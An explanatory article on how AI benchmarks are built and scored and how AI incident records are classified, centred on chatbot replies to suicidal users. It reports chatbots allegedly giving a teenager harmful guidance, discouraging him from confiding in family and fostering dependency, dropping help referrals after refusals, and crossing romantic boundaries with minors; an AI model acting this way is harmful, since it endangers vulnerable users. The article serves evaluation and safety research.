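# How AI benchmarks are designed and how AI incidents are classified

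## What a benchmark and an incident record are

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Researchers give it to an AI system to support a claim about that system, for example that it can reason or that it refuses harmful requests. An AI incident record is a short, structured account of an event in which an AI system played a part in harming someone, or nearly did. Editors, and sometimes software, compile these records from news stories, court filings and company statements, and sort them using a taxonomy, a set of defined categories.

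People use benchmarks and incident records to learn how AI systems fail. Benchmarks cover failures that someone anticipated and could stage under controlled conditions. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that a released system may meet attackers and uses that no tester anticipated. Incident records publicly document what happens in those cases.

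### The four parts of a benchmark

A benchmark combines a construct, a task, a metric and a claim. The construct is the quality that the benchmark's makers want to measure but cannot observe directly. The task is what the system has to do, in practice a collection of items (single questions or prompts). The metric turns the system's responses into a score, and the claim is what people then conclude about the system. This scheme follows *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks that calls the construct a "phenomenon".

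Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for language models, released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer word problems such as this one: Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so how many does each person get? A solver multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, converts that to 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get 6. People wrote about 8,500 such problems, each taking two to eight steps, and Cobbe and colleagues set aside 1,000 for testing. The metric is exact match. A program counts an item as correct if the model's final number matches the answer key, and reports the share of correct items.

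The claim is easy to overlook because it is not in the dataset. A claim about the construct, such as "This model can do multi-step mathematical reasoning," needs more support than a test result like "This model solved 90 percent of the test problems," because exact match checks only the last number. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

The score also depends on the form of the model's answer. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of the problems when trained to write out the steps, but only 5.2 percent when trained to give just the final answer. The prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts that testers allow also affect the score. Researchers call this surrounding software and its settings the harness, and a claim about a model is incomplete unless it describes the harness.

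School mathematics is relatively easy to define as a construct because people broadly agree on what solving a word problem means. Many other constructs are less settled. Among the benchmarks in the review that defined their construct, Bean and colleagues judged 47.8 percent of the definitions to be contested, and they give "harmlessness" as an example.

Testing rival systems on shared data goes back to machines for reading handwriting. Around 1960, several American laboratories were building these machines, and each evaluated its method on its own samples. Highleyman and Kamentsky of Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards, and ran other teams' methods on them. One method whose inventors had reported 78.4 percent accuracy scored 19.6 percent on the shared data, according to Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*.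 Highleyman then mailed the cards to anyone who paid for copying and postage, but warned that they were only an incomplete and temporary standard. Bledsoe, one of the inventors of the low-scoring method, later trained it on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten. Orr and Kang think this is probably the first documented split between training and test data.

In the 1980s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made the habit a policy. AI researchers had lost their funders' trust by overpromising, and DARPA responded with the Common Task Framework, in which a government standards institute defined the tasks, distributed the data and did the scoring. Researchers built their systems on public data, and the evaluators scored them on data the systems had not seen, a feature that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats as crucial. This let funders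 follow progress without relying on engineers' own claims. GSM8K follows the same practice by reserving 1,000 problems for testing.

### The parts of an incident record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of AI incidents that editors maintain by hand from submitted reports. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, took inspiration for it from an aviation database and a cybersecurity list. US law requires the aviation industry to report accidents and incidents to the Federal Aviation Administration, and the aviation database combines flight-log data with the findings of expert investigators. The cybersecurity list gives every publicly known software vulnerability a number, so that everyone can refer to it the same way.

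The word "incident" changed meaning in the move from aviation to AI. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is an event that made an accident much more likely. McGregor gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. The AIID uses "incident" for both harm and near misses, though other organizations define the term differently.

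The more important change is the source of the information. When the AI Incident Database began, no law required AI companies to report anything, so its first editors followed links and search results to press and research coverage. In the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, its maintainers therefore ask readers to treat the contents as "public incidents", not as everything known to have gone wrong. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) relays the criticism that press coverage is a poor guide to how an implementation failed.

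A record in the AI Incident Database (AIID) consists of an incident ID and its reports. The incident ID is the editors' own brief account of an event, and they attach every report about the event to it. A report is a source document, such as an article or a court filing. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) instructs editors that a later lawsuit over the same event is normally another report, not a second incident.

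*Incident 1192* (2025) in the AI Incident Database concerns a chatbot's responses to a user who spoke of suicide. The record consists of allegations, many from a lawsuit the user's parents filed against OpenAI.

| Part of the record | What the editors enter | Incident 1192 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What happened, to whom and when | A 16-year-old died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversation with a chatbot. It reportedly offered empathy but allegedly also gave harmful guidance and at times discouraged him from confiding in his family. |
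| System | The AI system, its developer and its deployer | ChatGPT and the model GPT-4o; OpenAI |
| Those harmed | People, groups or institutions | The boy, his family, and wider classes such as minors and vulnerable chatbot users |
| Sources | The attached reports | Eight reports, including newspaper articles and a statement by OpenAI |
| Labels | Categories from one or more taxonomies | Human-computer interaction; overreliance and unsafe use; main cause "AI"; after deployment; unintentional |

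The editors can include an event without finding that the system was the sole or even the main cause of the harm. Atherton and McGregor propose asking whether the particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. If so, the editors leave the event out of the database. Otherwise, the system counts as "implicated", which leaves open whether the developer broke the law or the product had a defect.

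Other databases build their records differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically groups news stories. The OECD's entry for the same death, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), has an AI-generated summary and a paragraph explaining the event's classification.

### The same conversation in a benchmark and in a database

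*DistressBench* (2026) tests how a chatbot responds when a user talks about wanting to hurt themselves. It has 718 simulated conversations, each with a rubric that clinicians wrote. The score depends on what the model does in response to distress, so a stock refusal does not by itself determine the score. After a run, the researchers have the model's exact words and a score for each conversation, and the same material for every other model they tested. Because the users are simulated, the researchers have no data on what happens to a real person after the chatbot replies.

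An AIID editor normally creates a record only if someone was harmed or nearly harmed, however bad the system's reply was. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a false or offensive response is not automatically an incident, and that they should normally leave out failures confined to testing. If someone was harmed, the editor can record the outcome, the people affected and the system's alleged role. Editors see the conversation mostly through passages that journalists and lawyers chose to quote.

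Benchmarks and incident records can also cover different lengths of time. In *DistressBench*, 416 of the 419 conversations with more than one turn have exactly three user turns. In Incident 1192, the alleged conversations about suicidal thoughts began in January 2025 and the death occurred in April. A chatbot might score high on three-turn exchanges and still respond badly over months of conversation with one person.

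### Harm, failure mode and cause

McGregor mentions a case in which a man posted "good morning" on social media, the platform's software translated it as "attack them", and the police arrested him. The harm is the man's arrest. The failure mode is the way the system departed from what its makers intended, in this case by translating a greeting as a threat.

The cause is whatever explains the failure and its consequences, and there may be several. Perhaps the translation model was trained on too little text in that dialect, the screen did not label the words as a machine translation, or the officers did not ask anyone who spoke the language. Each of these possible causes would call for a different remedy.

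Different failure modes can lead to the same harm. A wrongful arrest, for example, can result from a mistranslated greeting or from a false match by a face-recognition system. A failure can also occur without causing harm, as happens with most mistranslated greetings.

For this reason the AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts separate sets of labels. Its *List of taxonomies* includes one for kinds of harm, one for the technological and process factors behind an incident, and one from the MIT AI Risk Repository that combines a list of risk areas with a few questions about cause. Causes are the hardest to label from outside. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", because public reports seldom contain the engineering details.

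In the chatbot case, the harm is the death. The alleged failure mode is a pattern of replies that included harmful guidance and discouraged the boy from talking to his family. The parents' lawsuit alleges that the cause was design choices that nurtured dependency and safeguards that failed. A benchmark such as *DistressBench* can detect only the failure mode. A poor reply to a simulated user harms no one, and a low score doesn't show why the reply was poor.

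### Validity and reliability

A bathroom scale is unreliable if someone steps on it three times in a minute and it reads 70, 74 and 67 kilograms. If it reads 73 every time for a person who weighs 70 kilograms, it is reliable but wrong. Even if the scale correctly reads 70 every time, the reading is weak evidence that the person is physically fit, because muscle and fat both add to weight. Using the reading this way lacks construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the construct, in this case physical fitness. How strong the evidence is depends on the claim, and researchers have several ways of checking it.

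GSM8K shows how a test can be reliable and wrong. Among the sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print is one about a party with 36 cans of soda and six people, of whom three drink three cans each, two drink four, and one drinks five. That makes 22 cans, so 14 are left. The printed solution adds a stray 3 to the total and arrives at 11. An exact-match program using that key would mark the correct answer wrong on every run, with perfect consistency. (Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of their problems contain errors serious enough to break them.)

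Consistency is harder to get when people do the scoring. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced it, and the researchers computed the clinicians' agreement after every 30 conversations. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations about adolescent mental health, clinicians still disagreed on some ratings after two calibration sessions. *DistressBench* reports that clinicians' safety labels for single turns of a conversation were not reliable.

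Incident labels raise the same two problems. The labels are reliable if a second coder reading the same sources would choose the same categories. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AIID hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Even simpler fields can be filled in differently. The entry for Incident 1192 lists GPT-4o and ChatGPT alongside OpenAI as developers, but under Atherton and McGregor's current guide, editors should leave products out of that field.

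Whether a label is valid depends on what a reader wants to infer from it. Software assigned the MIT labels to Incident 1192, including "AI" as the main cause. That label records which entity is *presented* as the main cause, so it is fair evidence of how the sources described the incident but much weaker evidence of what caused the death. The evidence about the cause would be no stronger if the software gave the same answer a hundred times.

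## How benchmark questions are chosen and written

Before any model takes a benchmark, its designers have settled most of what it can detect. They define the construct they want to measure, split it into parts, describe the tasks that could test it, and sample from those tasks. Then they write items and answer keys, ask experts to review them, measure how well people do on the items, pilot them, and discard some. Every step leaves some failures that the benchmark can't detect, and readers can't tell which ones from the final score alone.

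The review by Bean and colleagues provides the broadest evidence on how people build benchmarks. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522, which 29 experts read and cut to 445. The experts then filled in a questionnaire on what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its metric and its claims. The review covers only peer-reviewed articles from 2018 to 2024, so it omits newer benchmarks and those that companies release without peer review.

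The experts also disagreed with each other fairly often. Two of them independently coded each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their mean kappa was .524. Kappa adjusts the rate of agreement for chance. For a question with k possible answers, Bean and colleagues compute it as (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where P is the share of papers on which the two experts agreed. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than random answers would, and 1 means they always agreed. On the yes-or-no question of whether a paper defines its construct at all, they agreed 53.7 percent of the time, for a kappa of only .073. Agreement was also poor on how builders sampled their items (.122) and on how closely the tasks resemble real use (.146), so the percentages reported on these three points are rough.

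### Defining the construct and splitting it

Words like "safety" and "reasoning" cover many ideas, so benchmark builders have to choose which one to measure. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) use mathematical ability as an example. A software engineer may want to know whether a model is accurate enough for one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking, so they need different tests. Bean and colleagues report that 78.2 percent of benchmarks define the concept they are meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions are contested.

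Failures that fall outside a benchmark's definition of what it measures can't lower the score. If builders define a safe reply as one that contains nothing harmful, a chatbot that gives every distressed user the same polite refusal gets full marks. Bean and colleagues advise builders to write down what they exclude, for instance that repeating memorised answers does not count as reasoning. The test still won't detect the excluded failures, but readers will know to look for them elsewhere.

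The experts classed 61.2 percent of the benchmarks as measuring a construct with several parts, and a single average over the parts can hide a large failure in one of them. *DistressBench* scores a chatbot's recognition of a crisis separately from its response. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one required step in its response, such as naming the right crisis service.

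*SAFE-Teen* shows that an overall score can also mislead when builders compare two conditions, because a lower overall failure rate can hide a type of failure that did not improve. It tested 18 chatbots with and without an instruction that the user was a teenager and needed extra care. With the instruction, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3 to 24.9 percent. Failures on emotional dependence, where a chatbot encourages a teenager to rely on it, fell from 54 to 15 percent, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 percent.

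### Describing the possible tasks and sampling from them

Once builders have defined the construct, they can describe the task space, meaning all the tasks that would count as a test of it. A benchmark contains only a small sample of these tasks. If the description leaves out a type of task, the sample will not include it, however carefully it is drawn.

Benchmarks for personal health tracking show how large the missing region can be. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026), in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, examined 53,587 tasks from eight benchmarks that test whether a model can help people who log their sleep, steps or blood sugar. Earlier research describes these people as deciding what to track, collecting the data, combining it, reflecting on it and acting on it, often with lapses and fresh starts. Yet of the 27,801 examples that Mirhosseini and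 Sefidgar could sort by type, 99.5 percent asked for analysis of data that the user already had. Fewer than 0.1 percent dealt with setting up the tracking. A model that gives bad advice about what to record could top all eight benchmarks. (A language model did much of the sorting, with about 90 percent accuracy where the researchers checked it, but an error rate of that size would not overturn so lopsided a result.)

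Bean and colleagues distinguish four ways to draw items from the task space. Many benchmarks use more than one, so the shares of benchmarks using each way add up to more than 100 percent.

| Method | How builders pick items | Example | Used at all | Sole method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Take a dataset that is already at hand | Questions from an existing mathematics exam | 39.3% | 12.3% |
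| Targeted | Map the task space and choose items from it deliberately | News sources with differing opinions, for a model to synthesise | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Keep every item in a larger set that meets a stated rule | Recent machine-learning articles, filtered and turned into literature-search questions | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random | Define the task space and draw from it by chance | Passages of informal text, for a model to rewrite as academic prose | 17.1% | 7.0% |

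Convenience sampling carries over whatever purpose the original dataset had. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that work out neatly by hand, which suits students with pencil and paper, but even a perfect score shows little about how a model handles larger numbers. Adding more AIME questions would not reveal a weakness there. Even so, 12.3 percent of the benchmarks rely only on convenience sampling, and another 27.0 percent use it in part.

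The source of a safety test's questions can also limit its findings. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested how models handle mental health crises, using messages from 12 existing datasets. The messages were in English and written by adults, so the findings apply only to English-speaking adults, as noted in the paper.

Targeted sampling avoids this problem but can cover only the regions the builders thought of. With criterion sampling, the problem is the selection rule. One of the health-tracking benchmarks labelled questions that needed clarification as "unanswerable". Mirhosseini and Sefidgar point out that people often ask vague questions and expect the model to ask for clarification, so this rule removed a common situation along with the failures that occur in it.

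Random sampling keeps the builders' preferences from affecting which cases are chosen, but it often misses rare ones. Suppose a dangerous situation makes up one in every 1,000 conversations and builders draw 500 at random. The chance of drawing none is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 percent. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing conversations into groups and drawing from each one, so that rare but serious cases are sure to appear. The average score then no longer reflects how often each case occurs in real use, unless the builders weight the groups accordingly.

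### Writing the items

Builders wrote new items by hand in 43.3 percent of the reviewed benchmarks, reused earlier benchmarks in 42.6 percent and generated items with language models in 31.2 percent. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a person's request into a working database query. Invented tasks, such as answering questions about what each speaker in a fictional conversation believes, were far more common, and 28.5 percent of the benchmarks used only invented tasks.

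Invented questions often lack the awkwardness of real requests. Some of the health-tracking benchmarks have users ask for the "std" of their data, where real users would ask how much it fluctuates. Others pack several conditions into one question, although people tend to start with a simple question and refine it. One item asks on how many days the user slept 519 minutes or less "today", which makes no sense. A model that does well on tidy wording may still misread a hesitant or rambling user.

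It also matters who writes the questions. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets that found several over-represented men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had produced most of the popular ones. A model could lack information about much of the world and lose few points on such a test.

For conversations, builders increasingly have a language model play the user. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians found the simulated users mostly realistic but repetitive. The simulated users also didn't always follow their instructions about how open to be. If a user who is supposed to hint at suicidal thoughts states them outright, the chatbot faces an easier test than the builders intended.

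### Answer keys and expert review

An answer key contains what its author counts as a good response. This is one number for a sum, but for a conversation it is usually a rubric, a list of things the reply should and shouldn't do. *DistressBench* has 6,901 such criteria, nearly ten per conversation, each written for one scenario. *SAFE-Teen* instead distilled clinicians' notes on 72 scenarios into 22 general criteria and revised them over 11 rounds of review. General criteria make it easy to compare failures across scenarios, but they would miss details that criteria written for one scenario can include, such as which relative the user can safely call.

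A harmful reply can easily satisfy a short key. If the key for a suicidal message checks only whether the reply gives a crisis line, a chatbot could pass by supplying the number while also agreeing with the user that nobody would miss them. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) allows for this by letting its judge attach several labels to a single reply, some for harmful behaviour and some for protective. How to combine such labels into a score is a separate choice.

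Expert reviewers catch some, but not all, implausible items and wrong answer keys before release. In *SAFE-Teen*, a second clinician checked every scenario for realistic age, wording and level of risk. A stricter approach is to have experts answer the questions. GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions, includes only items that two independent experts both answered correctly, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026). This removes many faulty questions, but also sound ones that competent people get wrong or disagree about, so the benchmark can't show how a model behaves where experts are divided.

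### Human baselines

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same items as the model under comparable conditions. A model that scores 60 percent is far behind people if they score 95 percent, but slightly ahead if they score 55. A low human score can also reveal ambiguous or impossible items, which would otherwise look like failures of the model. Only 32.4 percent of the reviewed benchmarks compare models with people.

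A benchmark's human baseline depends on who takes the test. Experts, students and paid online workers will set different baselines, so a builder who wants to make a model look better or worse can choose the group that does so. The experts who validated GPQA Diamond can't serve as its baseline, because the benchmark kept only questions they had answered correctly. A baseline for a crisis benchmark would require clinicians to answer, without preparation, the same messages as the chatbots and someone to score their replies with the same rubric, so an example reply written by a clinician isn't enough.

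Baselines are one of several kinds of evidence that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found at least one kind in 53.4 percent of the articles, although inter-rater agreement on that question was low (kappa = .305).

### Piloting and filtering

Before release, benchmark builders usually test the questions on a few models and drop any questions that don't seem useful. The most common filter removes questions that current models answer correctly. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, discarded every multiple-choice question that both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly. The aim was to exclude questions that a model could answer from memory.

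This kind of filtering changes what a score means, because it lowers the average by removing questions the models can already answer. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, reports enough detail to calculate the effect. It tested 2,200 candidate questions on four models, kept the 1,013 that at most half of the models answered correctly, and then had those reviewed by hand. Of the 1,013 questions, 147 were solved by none of the models, 256 by exactly one and 610 by exactly two, so the four models average about 36 percent on them. On all 2,200 questions, the same models must have averaged between 57 and 71 percent, because at least three of the four had solved each discarded question.

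A score on a filtered benchmark describes performance on questions that certain older models found hard. It can help rank new models, but it is a poor estimate of how often a model fails across the full range of tasks. Filtering also raises the share of flawed questions. A question that every model misses may be difficult, but it may also be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which is why *ARCH-B* added a manual review.

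Removing the questions that one model can guess from the answer options alone may still leave questions that another model can guess. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an official examination for judges. The researchers removed every item that one model could answer from the options without seeing the question. On the remaining items, with the questions still hidden, that model scored 20.4 percent, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 percent. Ten of twelve other models gained almost nothing from the options, so the filter worked against most models.

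The models used for filtering may also get unfair scores. *ARCH-B* puts them at a disadvantage because its builders selected questions that those models got wrong. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, considers the opposite problem, that a model might benefit because its own behaviour shaped the data. To check for this, its builders compared 15 models from the families they had used for filtering with three general-purpose models from other families.

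Another objection to dropping solved items from safety tests is that a newer model may fail where an older one succeeded. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots with users who mentioned suicide and turned down help. In all five pairs, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner. If benchmark builders had dropped the items that the older versions passed, they might have removed the ones that would have revealed this decline.

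### A small benchmark for replies about self-harm

Suppose a team wants to test how chatbots reply to users who mention self-harm. It defines the construct as replying in a way that keeps the user safe and helps them reach other people. It excludes therapy over several months and anything the user does after the conversation. It divides the construct into noticing the risk, asking about immediate safety, suggesting help available where the user lives, and responding well if the user resists. The team then describes the task space with five factors.

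| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| What the user mentions | Self-injury without a wish to die; thoughts of suicide; intent to act |
| How they mention it | Plainly; by hinting |
| What they do when the chatbot suggests help | Accept; decline; change the subject |
| Age | 15; 35 |
| Language | English; Arabic |

These values make 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations. Clinicians who work in each language write five conversations for every combination, 360 in total. They write a rubric for each conversation, and a second clinician reviews the work. Crisis counsellors answer the same messages to provide a baseline. After a pilot, the team fixes unclear items but keeps those that current chatbots handle well. The design is feasible but expensive, and the team will feel some pressure to simplify it.

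The easiest simplification is to send one message and score one reply. The user then can't react to the chatbot's suggestion, so only 24 combinations remain. In favor of this approach, *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) points out that the first reply may be the only chance to establish safety, and treats a single-turn score as a conservative lower bound on performance.

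Nepal and colleagues' results count against the second half of that argument. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which the user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The first reply recommended such help in 99.7 percent of the conversations, so on that measure a single-turn test would have found almost no difference between the chatbots. Once the user began refusing, Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support.

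It is less clear which of these chatbots failed. Nepal and colleagues say nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, and the most persistent one rarely asked about the user's safety after the subject changed. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2.0 percent asked what was stopping the user from doing so. Repeating a phone number ten times may be no better than dropping it after one refusal. The team can only examine this question if its benchmark goes beyond the first reply.

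Writing everything in English halves the remaining combinations, to 12. Builders have a practical reason to do this, because good clinical data are common in English and rare in many other languages, as *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) notes. But English questions don't test whether a chatbot understands how people elsewhere talk about suicide. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) explains that callers use spoken dialects that differ from standard written Arabic, and that religious and social taboos affect what they will say. Questions translated from English would probably reflect neither the dialects nor the taboos.

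It is unclear how much worse chatbots perform in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker in other languages, by an amount that depends on the type of harm, but this general finding may not apply to conversations about self-harm. Using only English questions also makes it easier to miss replies that refer the user to a service in the wrong country, which *Between Help and Harm* found even in English.

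If the team also makes every user an adult, six of the original 72 combinations remain, or 30 of the 360 conversations. Some failures occur only when the user is a minor. A teenager may hide self-harm for fear that a professional will tell their parents, and the adult a chatbot suggests calling may be the one hurting them. Romantic role-play that might be acceptable with an adult is a failure with a 15-year-old. The chatbots in *SAFE-Teen* failed on romantic or sexual boundaries in 26 percent of the relevant cases when they had no instruction about the user's age.

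*SAFE-Teen* found that, without the instruction about age, failures on emotional dependence were 17.6 percentage points more common when the teenager declined outside help than when they accepted it. A test with adult users and single messages would miss this difference, because it would have no teenage users and no later message in which the user declines help. *SAFE-Teen* didn't run the same scenarios with adults, so it can't show that chatbots treat teenagers worse overall.

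## How answers are scored and how uncertain the scores are

After a chatbot has replied to all 360 conversations in the self-harm benchmark, the team needs a rule for judging each reply and an estimate of how far the final score could be off.

### Exact match, partial credit and automatic tests

Exact match, which GSM8K uses, takes little compute and gives the same score each time it is run on the same answers. But the scoring program marks "1/2" wrong when the key has "0.5", unless the programmer allowed for that. It also marks lucky guesses right, so a model that guesses at random on four-option questions scores about 25 percent. Exact match needs a single right answer, so it can't score replies to a distressed user.

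Partial credit gives a fraction of a point to an answer that is partly right. For questions about a text, programs often compute an F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the key with the share of the key's words that appear in the answer. If the key is "the drug is not safe" and the model writes "the drug is safe", the F1 score is about 0.9, although the answer is dangerously wrong. Rubrics can also give a high score to a harmful answer. A reply that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria gets 0.9, even if the one it fails is to avoid describing a method of suicide.

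Automatic tests check the results of a model's work. To test code, a program runs it on prepared inputs. To test an agent (a model that acts through tools), a program may inspect the end state, such as the contents of a booking database. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of the tasks in an airline-booking benchmark. If the right outcome is an unchanged booking, checking the database can't distinguish an agent that correctly refused a request from one that never read it.

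### Human raters and model judges

People can assess open-ended replies, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports, and two experts who saw the same pair agreed only 58 percent of the time. A language model acting as judge agreed with individual experts 68 percent of the time, though with only ten pairs the 95 percent interval runs from 54 to 80 percent.

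Benchmarks now commonly use a model to judge replies against a rubric. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tested how well this works for replies to users with psychosis. They wrote 16 messages based on published clinical cases and collected replies from four chatbots. Two people then answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies, such as whether it validated the user's delusion. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the questions.

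The two raters reached a kappa of .80 and then settled their disagreements by discussion. Agreement with that consensus depended considerably on which model was the judge, with kappas of .75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, .68 for Qwen and .56 for Kimi. Agreement also varied between the seven questions, with kappas from .34 to .97, so the verdicts on a single question can be unreliable even when the overall kappa is high.

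Other studies have found similar agreement with experts. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), model judges reached kappas of .77, .82 and .84 on three scores when compared with the combined labels of five experts, within the range of the experts' agreement with each other. The .84 is a weighted kappa, which penalises a judge less for missing by one level than by several. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found a median kappa of .78 across the ten that gave one.

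Whether 0.75 is good enough depends on the use. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.70 on a related statistic for safety scoring, and 0.80 when the score decides whether a system may be released. He found no such figure in 26 of the 55 papers on agent evaluation he examined, but he chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share may not hold for the field.

Judges also have biases that may not show up in an agreement figure. Li and colleagues list preferences for the first answer, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and the output of related models. Researchers can reduce these biases by shuffling the answers, hiding which model wrote each one, and controlling their length. Reese and colleagues chose judges that had not written any of the replies.

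Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) argues that a panel of nine can be equivalent to about two independent judges, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Under the usual formula for averaging correlated measurements, n judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so a correlation of about 0.44 reduces nine judges to two. In Reese and colleagues' study, a majority vote of the three judges reached .74, no better than Gemini alone.

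A judge's mistakes can bias the measured rate of harmful replies, even over a large sample. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. If 1 percent of replies are harmful, it will flag 5.85 percent of all replies: 0.9 percent that are harmful and 4.95 percent that are safe. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most pipelines treat such verdicts as the truth, and it builds both error rates into the estimate instead. In the simplest version of this correction, researchers subtract the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then divide by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here, (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 0.01, or 1 percent. The correction is fragile when failures are rare. If the researchers believed the false-alarm rate was 6 percent, they would get an estimate slightly below zero.

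### The standard error of a pass rate

Even if every answer is scored correctly, a different sample of questions would give a somewhat different result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and estimates how far the observed score is likely to be from the average over the whole pool.

Suppose a model passes each item with probability p, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Its average score is p. Because 1² is 1 and 0² is 0, the average squared score is also p. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so it is p − p², or p(1 − p). For independent items the variances add, so the total over n items has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get the pass rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

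SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95 percent of samples give a pass rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. (For partial-credit scores, Miller notes, this formula tends to give intervals that are too wide, and researchers should use the actual spread of the scores.)

Suppose model A passes 70 percent of 200 items and model B passes 74 percent. Their standard errors are √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points, and √(0.74 × 0.26 / 200), or 3.1 points. If the two samples were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.2² + 3.1²), or about 4.5 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for B's lead would then be 4 points plus or minus 8.8, so the data would be compatible with A being as much as 4.8 points better.

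But both models took the same 200 items, and they mostly passed and failed the same ones.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 134 | 6 |
| **A fails** | 14 | 46 |

A paired comparison subtracts A's score from B's on each item, which gives +1 on the 14 items that only B passed, −1 on the six that only A passed, and 0 on the other 180. The average difference is 0.04 and the average squared difference is 20/200, or 0.10. The variance is 0.10 − 0.04², or 0.0984, and the standard error is √(0.0984/200), about 2.2 points. The same results now give an interval of 4 points plus or minus 4.3, half as wide as before.

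The interval still barely includes zero. If the two models were equally good, each of the 20 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12 percent of the time. B is probably better, but this evidence for it is weak.

Detecting smaller differences between models takes more questions. In Miller's example, with plausible assumptions about how much the models' scores vary and overlap, a benchmark needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. Many benchmarks are smaller, and researchers often ignore the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a finding by Bean and colleagues that only 16 percent of the articles they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

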